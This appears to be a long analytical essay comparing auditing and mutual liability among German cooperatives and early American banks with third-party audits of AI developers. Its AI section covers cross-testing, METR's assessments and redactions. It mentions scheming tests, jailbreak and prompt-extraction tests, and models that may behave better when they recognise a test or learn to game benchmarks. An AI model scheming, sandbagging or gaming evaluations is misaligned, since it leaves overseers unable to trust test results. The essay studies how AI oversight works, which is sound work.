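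A dishonest treasurer had cost the cooperative at Seiters in Nassau nearly 100,000 marks. The association persuaded him and the management committee to repay part of the loss, and the central institution lent the rest.

The cooperatives paid for this advice and did not always want it. In 1910, an association in East Prussia charged 20 marks a year, 3 percent of the previous year's profit, and 10 marks for each day of auditing, plus expenses. The Raiffeisen association in Thuringia complained that its members should keep fixed opening hours, which had little to do with auditing.

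The double role also made the audit less independent. An auditor who had advised a treasurer on his loan papers would be checking his own advice at the next audit. Auditors who also helped to found cooperatives might later have to report that founding one of them had been a mistake.

The associations published statistics and general complaints, but they tried to settle an individual cooperative's problems quietly. *A "Friend and Advisor"* compares the associations to certifiers that say only whether a product meets a standard. Depositors could see that a cooperative still belonged to its association, but not whether it was excellent or had barely passed. This protected weak cooperatives from a panic while they fixed their problems, but it also made membership a weak signal unless the association was prepared to expel cooperatives that never fixed them.

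### The Irish copy

In the 1890s, Irish reformers led by Horace Plunkett's Irish Agricultural Organisation Society began to copy Raiffeisen's cooperatives. Most of the Irish cooperatives had disappeared by the early 1920s. In a 1994 article, *A Failed Institutional Transplant*, Guinnane traced the failure partly to features of the German system that the Irish version lacked. The Irish societies attracted few local deposits and relied on loans from public bodies. Their auditing was weak, and neighbours were reluctant to make one another repay.

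These weaknesses probably made one another worse. Savers with money in a village bank have a reason to watch its borrowers, which a public lender in Dublin could not do for them. An Irish auditor also had less leverage over a society, because there was no strong central institution, owned by the societies, that could cut off its credit.

Colvin and McLaughlin (2014), in *Raiffeisenism Abroad*, put more weight on competition. They compared Ireland with the Netherlands, where Raiffeisen's model arrived at about the same time and flourished. The Dutch banks found niches with few competitors and made use of the religious divisions in rural society. They also funded themselves largely from members' savings. In Ireland, established banks already served the countryside and left little room for newcomers, even well-organised ones.

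On this account, better auditors would not have saved the Irish societies. The Dutch comparison does not settle whether this is right, because the Dutch cooperatives had both a gap in the market and central banks that inspected them. Ireland is therefore weak evidence that audits alone decide whether a cooperative system survives, but it does suggest that copying the local cooperative without the institutions above it is risky.

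### The audit today and three recent failures

A German cooperative bank's auditing association now audits it every year. For banks, German commercial law generally requires more than half of the association's managing directors to be certified public accountants. The association can also call a general meeting itself if it thinks a cooperative's members have not been properly told about serious findings, whereas Schwamborn's employers in 1909 had to rely on letters.

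Three recent failures show that serious trouble can still get past this system, or at least outlast it:

- VR-Bank Bad Salzungen Schmalkalden, a small bank in Thuringia, expanded far beyond its home region and became known for its business with football clubs. BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, intervened in 2023.
- Volksbank Dortmund-Nordwest got into difficulty through its investments in property funds.
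- Volksbank Düsseldorf Neuss lost around €100 million in a suspected fraud.

All three needed help from the protection scheme, through which the other cooperative banks pay for rescues. The help cost several hundred million euros in total.

The full audit reports on German banks are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the auditors missed these risks or the managers ignored the auditors' warnings. More thorough audits would help only if the auditors missed the risks.

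The three banks probably failed in different ways. Newspapers covered the football business at Bad Salzungen, so a lack of information can hardly have been the main problem. Somebody needed to stop the bank, but an auditing association cannot dismiss a bank's managers. The Dortmund bank's property funds were on its books, but deciding whether they were too risky or overvalued took judgement. Auditors are most likely to miss a well-planned fraud, as the forged receipts near Berlin had shown more than a century earlier.

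### Can an auditor be independent of its owners?

The banks own the association that audits them. Their fees help pay the auditors, and their representatives have a say in how the association is run. By ordinary auditing standards, this is an obvious conflict of interest that might make the auditors lenient.

Quabeck gave the movement's reply in 1913, arguing that association auditors knew cooperatives well because they worked only with them, and that their own prospects depended on the movement's success. A private auditor had less to lose when a client failed. Guinnane adds that because cooperatives shared a brand, each had good reason to want the others audited strictly. Cooperatives at the time complained that association auditors were stricter than private ones, which supports this argument.

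The associations' funding also helped keep the audits honest. Fees seldom covered the associations' costs, and money from the central institutions and small state subsidies often made up the difference. The central institutions had their own money at stake in the cooperatives, so they wanted honest information about them. A private auditor, by contrast, normally depends on the company it audits for its appointment and fee.

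The federations' reply is fairly strong on finding problems early but weaker on disclosure. If one bank's bad news can hurt all the others, the members share an interest both in strict audits and in keeping the results quiet. An owner-run association may therefore inspect banks well but inform the public poorly.

The reply also depends on the number and size of an association's members. A village cooperative could not put much pressure on an association with thousands of small members. Germany now has fewer than 700 cooperative banks, many of them large, and an association would have more to lose by offending one of its biggest members.

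## Audits and cross-testing of AI developers

When Schwamborn audited the cooperative at Miel, most of what he needed was on paper in one village. An AI developer has no comparable set of books, so a safety inspector would have to examine the model itself, the company's research data and its security systems, and talk to senior staff. Much of what the inspector learned would be valuable to a competitor, which was of little concern at Miel.

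### Four objects of inspection

An inspector could examine how a model behaves, the records of its training and use, the company's security, or whether the company has followed its own safety policy. Each kind of inspection needs different access and exposes different secrets.

| Object of inspection | Access an inspector needs | What a competitor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Use of the model with some filters off and its reasoning visible | Little that a customer couldn't find out, though the reasoning could help train a rival model |
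| Training and deployment records | Computing use, training metrics, test scores for unreleased models, usage logs, interviews | Research methods, and how soon the next model is coming |
| Security | Monitoring systems and access controls, with permission to attack them | Weak points, which would also help thieves |
| Compliance with the developer's own policy | Unredacted risk reports, the evidence behind them, the staff who made the decisions | Forecasts, release plans, internal disagreements |

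A model's behaviour is the easiest thing to inspect, but testing it won't reveal every lapse in how a company runs the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen a model's use for dangerous content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, the company had not noticed the gap earlier. An outsider testing the model with its filters off could not have found the gap, but someone reading the deployment logs might have.

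Even small security inspections can be productive. One employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. METR reported new vulnerabilities in both systems.

If a developer will not open its records, an evaluator can still ask it questions. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 in 2025, and METR, the evaluator, wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers had increased its confidence in its test results. Written answers are useful, but an auditor with only a treasurer's written answers would not have discovered the theft at Maulburg.

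### The cross-tests of 2025

In cross-testing, one developer tests a rival's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind. Each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both relaxed some safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run.

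OpenAI found strengths and weaknesses in its rival's models:

- In one test, a model had to protect a password in its instructions while a user tried to trick it into revealing it. Both Claude models got perfect scores, as did OpenAI's o3.
- The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On questions designed to provoke false statements, they declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.
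- On tests of scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* put the average across all the models below 25 percent.

Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of the results, reported that o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that these included requests about drug synthesis and biological weapons.

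Each company therefore published results in which a competitor's model beat its own, which is some evidence that rivals can test one another honestly. But neither had much to lose, because the exercise had no pass mark and a bad result carried no penalty beyond embarrassment.

OpenAI also warned against treating the scores as a strict comparison. In one test, OpenAI sent Claude a series of messages that people had already used to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. Claude did well, but the messages had been devised for those models, and Claude might have had different weaknesses that nobody was looking for.

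The exercise covered only the first row of the table. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, the interface that customers' software uses. It did not get access to unreleased models, training records or security systems, so its testers' access was closer to a customer's than to a bank auditor's. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and discussed how to make future rounds easier, but the two companies do not appear to have published a second round by December 2026. According to Briefly, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests in a dispute over terms of use. A rival that tests by invitation can therefore lose its access over a commercial dispute. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers have tried sharing evidence privately and found it very difficult for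 social and legal reasons.

METR, an outside organization, has since had deeper access than either company gave the other. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how, from February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

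### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR went further at Anthropic, where it investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

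Anthropic gave METR access to much of the information in the second row of the table, including training metrics, computing use and test scores for unreleased models, but could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

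*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that one model had been an unusual jump and that the underlying pace of progress was the same. The internal records also covered unreleased models, which made that explanation much harder to defend. A rival testing through an API would not have had access to those models.

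METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

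In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in its own policy. Brinsa reports that METR also suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could reply that the figure, 1.97, is less than two. Even so, the review is the nearest thing in the AI industry to an auditor comparing a bank's published accounts with its ledger, and only an evaluator with the private version of the report could have done it.

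The public cannot check most of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The company told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether a finding depended on it. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

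Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide could also give it.

In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to its employees'. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six people received nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. But if a company can remove evidence from a report, it can still make the report much less convincing.

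### What counts as an audit

People use "audit", "assessment" and "safety case" loosely in AI discussions. The White House wants each signatory of the accord to hire an "auditor". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the same pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators". The Frontier Model Forum titled its August 2025 technical report on the subject *Third-Party Assessments*.

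In an audit, an independent party checks a claim against a standard set in advance and gives an opinion on whether the claim meets it. An assessment can be any expert examination, including one with no pass mark. A safety case is a structured argument, usually the developer's own, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An outsider can review a safety case, but writing one does not count as being audited.

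On these definitions, METR's study of Anthropic's research speed was an assessment. Its review of the August risk report was closer to an audit, because Anthropic's policy contained a threshold to compare with the evidence. But Anthropic had written that threshold and could change it. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had replaced its simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones by August. More detail may make a threshold easier to check, but an auditor needs to know which version applies, and the company under audit shouldn't decide that.

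Without a standard for evidence, an auditor and a developer can also disagree indefinitely about whether a claim has enough support. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It criticised the report's use of a staff survey because of the sample size, the survey's framing and previous research showing that reliable answers to such questions are hard to get. There was no agreed rule on how many staff a developer must survey, or on whether a survey counts as evidence.

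Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature. Developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training has taught the model to game it. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

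The argument is persuasive about whether a model is safe, but less so about whether a company did what it promised. Schwamborn noticed that the head of the supervisory committee had been dead for a year, which required no theory of credit risk. An AI auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests required by its policy, whether it ran them before staff began using the model, and whether its classifiers worked all year. The auditors due by 31 December could start with these checks. A company could pass them all and still build a dangerous model, so the checks would complement the investigations that Cotra wants.

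### A loan ledger and a model test

Two auditors who add up the same column in a ledger should get the same total. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a test of its behaviour is a sample. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent trials is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A tester who runs 1,000 trials has a 63 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses, and needs about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance. If the fault occurs once in a million uses, a 95 percent chance requires about three million trials. These figures assume that the test resembles real use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. If either assumption fails, the chance of detection will usually be lower, and a federation will need a larger penalty to deter cheating.

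Grading also introduces errors. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. A federation that had fined Anthropic based on the raw scores might have punished it for errors in OpenAI's grader.

Thresholds are a bigger problem. Whether the supervisory committee had approved a large loan was a yes-or-no question that Schwamborn could check. If a federation required extra safeguards from any developer whose progress had doubled in speed, the answer would be less clear. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmark scores, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives about equally consistent with the data. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Whether Anthropic needed the extra safeguards would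 have depended on which analysis the federation chose.

The federation could reduce this problem by specifying the calculation, including which models to count, before anyone knew the result. Financial accounting also relies on conventions, such as how to value a doubtful loan, and an imperfect convention is still useful if it applies equally to every firm. But developers would learn to perform well on whatever measure the federation chose.

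Audit results also become outdated faster for AI developers than for cooperative banks. A rural cooperative might lend for ten years, so last year's audit still described most of its loans. In September 2026, METR published summaries of its evaluations of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks apart. Its review of how Anthropic had judged the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, nearly four months later. The tests become outdated too. According to the blog post on the August risk report, the best tests of whether models could automate research tasks had saturated, meaning they could no longer measure further improvement.

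An annual audit on the German pattern would therefore miss too much. Starting an inspection when most of a developer's staff get access to a new model would make more sense, because a model can help build its successor long before the public sees either one. METR collected the dates of staff access at Anthropic.

### Inspection by rivals or by outsiders

Rivals have much of the necessary expertise because they build similar models and have seen similar failures. OpenAI found that some of Anthropic's tests covered areas OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing. An outside evaluator may have to rely more on the company's own information. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and the company's scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

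Outsiders could nevertheless cover a small industry. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks of work. Repeating this twice a year at all six signatories of the accord would take about 330 person-weeks, or seven full-time people. Seven specialists of that quality would be hard to find but not impossibly expensive. Security and compliance, which that figure excludes, would cost more.

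The need to protect company secrets is a strong reason to use outside auditors rather than rival developers. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers because it might help other developers, so it probably would not let those developers inspect the original material. However, an outside auditor that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses.

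Neither rival developers nor outside inspectors are fully independent. A rival may gain customers by finding a fault, or may overlook one in the hope of lenient treatment when it is inspected. Outsiders may be too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

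Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside a bank. METR lacks the legal authority those supervisors have. But it publicly challenged parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, so its social ties have not prevented it from criticizing the company.

METR has had less trouble with funding than the German associations did. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the autumn assessment but no payment, and it raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. This protects it from the loss of a client's fees. Few other auditors will have donors who give that much, and under the accord each company hires its own auditor.

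Instead of relying on rivals or hired outsiders, a federation of AI developers could employ its own auditors, as the German associations do, to inspect training records, security and compliance. It could withhold the unredacted reports from its member companies. SAFA plans only to certify auditors, which would help less if developers could still choose the most lenient one. Developers could continue to test each other's released models, since this reveals little to competitors.

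A federation could also copy the Raiffeisen group's use of "super-auditors". If the public cannot see the evidence behind a finding, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat part of the first evaluator's work and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic already works with several evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, so it would not have to open its records to many more people.

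## Mutual liability among banks

A second evaluator can show whether the first was right, but the other members of a federation still need a reason to act on a bad report. Mutual liability gives banks a strong reason, because it obliges members to pay when another member cannot meet its debts. In Germany, it began among individuals who belonged to the same cooperative.

### Liability inside one cooperative

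When a cooperative with unlimited liability failed, its creditors could pursue the members for any debts its assets did not cover. The Irish reformer Horace Plunkett wrote in 1904 that this arrangement seemed to work a miracle, because a village could be solvent even though hardly anyone in it was (quoted in Ghatak and Guinnane 1999, a review of joint-liability lending). A lender who would refuse sixty smallholders individually might lend to them as a group, because each would then care whether the others repaid.

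A creditor who could pursue any of sixty members would probably start with the one who owned the biggest farm, so rich villagers had the most to lose by joining and the most reason to be vigilant if they did. In regions with very unequal wealth, such as Germany east of the Elbe, Haas's group accepted that limited liability might be the only way to attract rich members. Raiffeisen's group opposed limited liability for all its local cooperatives. Many of Schulze-Delitzsch's cooperatives switched to it once the law of 1889 allowed them to. Most of these were in towns, where members knew less about one another than villagers did.

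Guinnane notes that cooperatives also forbade their members to borrow elsewhere. A neighbour who had guaranteed a loan therefore had less reason to worry about the borrower's other debts.

### The neighbour as monitor

*Thy Neighbor's Keeper* (Banerjee, Besley and Guinnane, 1994) models a cooperative designed to make members monitor one another. One member borrows and another does not. The borrower decides how much risk to take, and he is tempted to take too much because he keeps the profit if his project succeeds and cannot repay if it fails. An outside lender cannot observe his choice. The other member can, and can punish him for taking too much risk, but this takes effort, so the cooperative's rules have to make that effort worthwhile.

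Liability is one way to do it. Suppose the neighbour must pay a sum *D* if the loan fails. In a simplified version of the problem, monitoring effort *m* lowers the chance of failure by *a* × *m* and costs the neighbour *m*²/2. His expected gain from monitoring is

*aDm* − *m*²/2,

which is largest at *m* = *aD*. If his liability doubles, so does his effort.

The neighbour will also watch more closely if some of the money lent is his own savings. Paying him a higher interest rate on those savings gives him more to lose. But if the borrower has to pay that rate, he keeps less of the profit when he succeeds, and gambling becomes more attractive. A cooperative therefore has to set its terms together, and the best combination depends on local conditions. Heavy liability makes much more sense where neighbours can see one another's fields than in a town, where it would mostly frighten people who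 could not protect themselves.

Banerjee and colleagues used data from German credit cooperatives to test this theory against its rivals. Guinnane later wrote that some crucial differences in the design of cooperatives were rational adaptations to their surroundings. Cooperatives in villages and towns differed roughly as the theory implies, but the evidence covers only their rules, and nobody recorded how much time members spent watching their neighbours. Cooperatives also had no choice about liability before 1889, so the fact that older ones had unlimited liability does not show that it suited them.

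Few members at Limbach attended the general meeting, which fits poorly with the theory that liability makes members attentive. If they had unlimited liability, as members of most rural cooperatives did, it did not lead many of them to attend. Each may have assumed that someone else was monitoring the cooperative.

### Why a large group watches less

Suppose a group has *n* members, and one of them may cause a loss *L* that the other *n* − 1 share equally. Monitoring works as before, and the efforts of different peers add up. A peer who considers only his own share of the loss gains

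*aLm*/(*n* − 1) − *m*²/2,

and so chooses *m* = *aL*/(*n* − 1). If the peers decided together, they would count the whole loss instead of one share of it, and each would choose *m* = *aL*.

Monitoring creates a free-rider problem because every member benefits from it and would rather leave it to the others. In a group of six, each peer does a fifth of the monitoring that would be best for all of them, and in a group of 1,000, each does about a thousandth.

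If the loss is 100 and *a* is 0.01, the best effort is 1 per peer. In the group of six, each of the five peers makes an effort of 0.2, so together they cut the chance of a loss by one percentage point. With the best effort, they would cut it by five points.

The formula overstates monitoring in large groups because it lets a member do a thousandth of an inspection. In practice, he would have to travel to another village and become familiar with its books before he found anything. A peer's net gain from monitoring is half the square of his effort, which comes to 0.02 in the group of six and about 0.0000005 in the group of 1,000. Almost any fixed outlay of time or money would therefore stop members of the larger group from monitoring.

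The peers could instead hire one auditor and split the bill. Each would pay 1/(*n* − 1) of the cost and receive 1/(*n* − 1) of the benefit. Because these shares cancel out, every peer wants the auditor to make the full effort *aL*, however large the federation is. In the example, the audit is worth having as long as its fixed cost is below 0.5, compared with 0.02 for a peer acting alone in a group of six. Payment must be compulsory, however, because a peer who refused to pay would still be protected.

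Haas's group had more than 11,000 credit cooperatives by the First World War, and no village could have monitored all the others. Hiring auditors was the obvious solution, but someone then had to supervise the auditors.

Calomiris and Kahn (1990) apply the same reasoning to American banks in *Cooperative Arrangements for the Regulation of Banking by Banks*. They argue that the benefit of monitoring a neighbour falls as a group grows, so groups of banks that insured one another, such as city clearing houses, had to stay small and close together.

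### From neighbours to banks

The Germans were wary of extending liability from one cooperative to another. In 1872 Raiffeisen founded a central institution for the Prussian Rhineland. It was a cooperative with unlimited liability, and so were its members. Schulze-Delitzsch protested that this made the members of each village bank liable for the debts of all the other banks. He complained formally to the Reichstag, the national parliament, and Raiffeisen turned the institution into a joint-stock company. After 1889 nearly all new central institutions had limited liability.

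Schulze-Delitzsch had a point about incentives as well as fairness. A farmer could judge whether his neighbour was likely to repay a loan, but he could do nothing about a careless committee running a cooperative forty miles away. The German federations used audits and control of credit to discipline whole cooperatives, and reserved unlimited liability for people who could observe each other's conduct.

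Before the Civil War, American banks issued their own paper notes, which people used as money. If a bank failed, a labourer paid in its notes could lose his wages. FDIC (2024), a history from the federal deposit insurer, describes how Joshua Forman, a Syracuse businessman, proposed in 1829 that New York make its banks liable for one another's notes. He took the idea from the Hong merchants of Canton, who held special charters to trade with foreigners and were liable for one another's debts. Forman argued that New York's banks shared the privilege of issuing money and should "in common be answerable for that paper".

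Six states adopted some version of mutual liability among banks. New York, Vermont and Michigan each collected contributions from banks in an insurance fund. Indiana made its banks guarantee one another directly, without a fund. Ohio and Iowa combined a mutual guarantee with a fund.

| State | What backed the banks' debts | Banks taking part | Failures | Outcome for insured creditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
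| New York, 1829–66 | Fund | About 90 at the peak | 11 in 1840–42, a few later | Payment of all claims, some after years of delay |
| Vermont, 1831–66 | Fund | 16 at most | 2 | Full payment at one bank after 12 years, less than half at the other |
| Michigan, 1836–42 | Fund | 44 at the peak | All but one closed within three years | Nothing from the fund |
| Indiana, 1834–65 | Mutual guarantee of all debts | 13, then 20 from 1857 | None, though one closed for some months | No losses |
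| Ohio, 1845–66 | Mutual guarantee of notes, and a fund | About 33 | 4 | Full payment of notes |
| Iowa, 1858–65 | Mutual guarantee of notes, and a fund | 15 at most | None, after one rescue | No losses |

### Indiana's board

Indiana called its banks "branches" of the State Bank, but each was an independent business with its own shareholders and profits. The State Bank itself was a supervisory board and did no banking. The legislature appointed its president and four other directors, and each branch had one director, which gave the branches 13 of the 18 seats.

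The board could close a branch for insolvency, mismanagement or disobeying an order, and the branch could not appeal to the courts. The board could also restrict dividends and lending. Branches reported to the board every month, and an examiner visited each one twice a year without notice.

*Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States* (Golembe and Warburton, 1958) draws on the letters of Samuel Merrill, the first president of the State Bank of Indiana. In March 1840, Merrill sent an examiner to three northern branches with a list of 21 questions, including which directors had failed to pay down their loans and whether any of them had borrowed in other people's names to hide how much they owed.

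Merrill told Senator Henry Clay in 1841 that nearly all his difficulties came from large loans to insiders at a few branches, who had bought shares "not for the Dividends but to borrow money". At Lafayette, the cashier and several directors had borrowed heavily, and the branch's board refused to condemn the borrowing. Merrill wrote in 1838 that the branch would be suspended unless either the cashier or the directors who had used him left, and the cashier resigned.

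The State Board took much longer to act against the Lawrenceburgh branch. It began criticising the branch's loans to shareholders in 1839 but, despite having absolute power, closed it only in the autumn of 1843. The other branches went on accepting Lawrenceburgh's notes. The branch's affairs turned out to be better than they had looked, and it reopened the following February at no cost to the others. Despite the delay, the board had acted while the branch could still be saved.

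The guarantee gave the directors on that board a strong personal interest in the outcome. *An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement 2010) reports the economist Warren Weber's calculations of what an average branch would have had to pay if another average branch had failed. The cost was about 20 percent of the surviving branch's capital in Indiana and about 5 percent in Ohio.

The free-rider formula accounts for much of the gap. If all branches were the same size, 12 survivors would share a loss in Indiana and about 32 would in Ohio, so each Indiana branch's share would be about 2.7 times as large. Indiana's guarantee also covered every debt, while Ohio's covered only notes.

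Peers who pay for each other's losses but get none of the profits may be too cautious. Critics complained that Indiana's board kept its branches sound by depriving the state of the currency it needed.

### The insurance funds

Until 1837, New York's banks also chose two of the three bank commissioners, who examined each bank three times a year. But the commissioners could ask a court to stop a bank only if it was already insolvent or had broken the law, so they could not act against a reckless bank that was still solvent and law-abiding. They were also forbidden to own bank shares, which kept them impartial but meant that they lost nothing when a bank failed.

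The banks themselves had less at stake than Indiana's banks did. Each paid half a percent of its capital a year until it had paid 3 percent, and the yearly payment stayed at half a percent even if failures drained the fund. When the fund was already empty, another failure would prolong a bank's payments without raising that year's bill, which gave the bank only a weak reason to confront a neighbouring bank.

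In 1841 four banks failed, leaving claims of more than $1.7 million on a fund that had $572,000 available. Three more failed the next year. The state sold almost $1 million of bonds, which the surviving banks repaid through later contributions. The last creditors got their money by the end of 1847. People who could not wait sold their notes at discounts of 30 to 50 percent.

Michigan copied New York's system in 1836, just before a national panic. Its fund collected only about $3,000 and spent it all on administration. Bank failures left the fund about $1.2 million short. Vermont's fund recovered from its first bank failure but ended with a deficit because it had made unauthorised refunds to banks that withdrew.

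Ohio's arrangement of 1845 was more practical. Each branch put 10 percent of the value of its notes into a fund before it opened. If a branch failed, the solvent branches paid its noteholders at once, recovered their money from the fund, and refilled the fund by selling the failed branch's assets. The board also used special assessments to keep several troubled branches open. No Ohio branch failed in the panic of 1857. Depositors at the four branches that had failed earlier had no guarantee, and some may have lost money.

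### How good is the evidence for mutual guarantees?

Calomiris and Kahn call the systems in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa "extraordinarily successful" and contrast them with the "uniform failure" of the state-run funds. "Uniform failure" is too harsh on New York, whose fund eventually paid every claim, and the claim of extraordinary success depends heavily on Indiana. According to Clement, Weber found that insured banks outside Indiana generally failed about as often as uninsured chartered banks in the same or similar states, or somewhat more often.

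The economist Hartley doubts that any of the three guarantee systems was as successful as its admirers claim. The systems did not prevent panics. Indiana's branches, like banks across the country, stopped exchanging their notes for coin in May 1837.

Comparing the branches with Indiana's "free banks", which stood outside the guarantee, overstates the guarantee's benefit. At least 68 free banks suspended business between 1854 and 1863. But almost anyone who could deposit enough bonds with the state could open one, and some who did were swindlers, so the branches would probably have done better than these banks under any rules.

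Timing also helped some of the systems. Ohio's began during a recovery and Iowa's after the panic of 1857, whereas Michigan's had no chance to build up any money. Indiana's system had no fund and was three years old when the worst depression of the period began, so an easy start cannot explain its record. Golembe and Warburton found it hard to explain its survival by anything except the quality of its supervision.

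*Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865* (Weber, 2011) argues that a scheme controlled moral hazard to the extent that its members had both the power and the incentive to restrain one another. Indiana's banks had plenty of both, Ohio's had the power but less incentive, and New York's had little of either. The pattern fits the theory, but one outstanding system with 13 to 20 members is little evidence for a general rule.

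### Ohio, Maryland and Rhode Island

In the twentieth century, some American savings institutions set up their own insurers as an alternative to federal deposit insurance. Three of these insurers collapsed within six years of each other. Ohio's insurer was unrelated to the scheme of 1845.

| Insurer | Money in the fund | What it faced at one member | Who controlled it | Who finally paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
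| Ohio Deposit Guarantee Fund, 1985 | About $130 million | A loss of roughly $150 million at Home State | Member institutions | The members, through the lost fund, and the state |
| Maryland Savings-Share Insurance Corporation, 1985 | Under $300 million | Deposits of more than $800 million at Old Court | A board on which members had the majority | The members, through the lost fund, and the state |
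| Rhode Island Share and Deposit Indemnity Corporation, 1991 | About $25 million | A theft of about $13 million at Heritage | A board made up mostly of members' executives | The state, partly from sales tax |

Home State Savings Bank of Cincinnati had tied up a large amount of money with ESM, a securities dealer in Florida. State examiners had objected to this in the early 1980s, but neither the state nor the fund's other members stopped it. When ESM collapsed in March 1985, depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Home State and then from other members. On 15 March the governor closed all of the roughly 70 institutions the fund insured.

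The fund was roughly $20 million short, only about half a percent of the members' combined deposits, and a mutual guarantee could have covered the gap. But the members had counted their contributions to the fund as assets, so when it failed, even the sound ones had to write off part of their capital during a run. Ohio spent more than $100 million of public money to arrange a sale of Home State, and most of the other members had to obtain federal insurance before they could reopen fully.

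The run in Maryland came two months later. Jeffrey Levitt, the president of Old Court Savings and Loan, had been stealing from it and later went to prison. The insurer had known for months that Old Court was in trouble but kept quiet, partly because an announcement might have started a run. The German associations settled problems privately for the same reason, but Old Court was still growing, so the secrecy drew in more depositors. The governor limited withdrawals to $1,000 a month, and some depositors waited years for the rest of their money.

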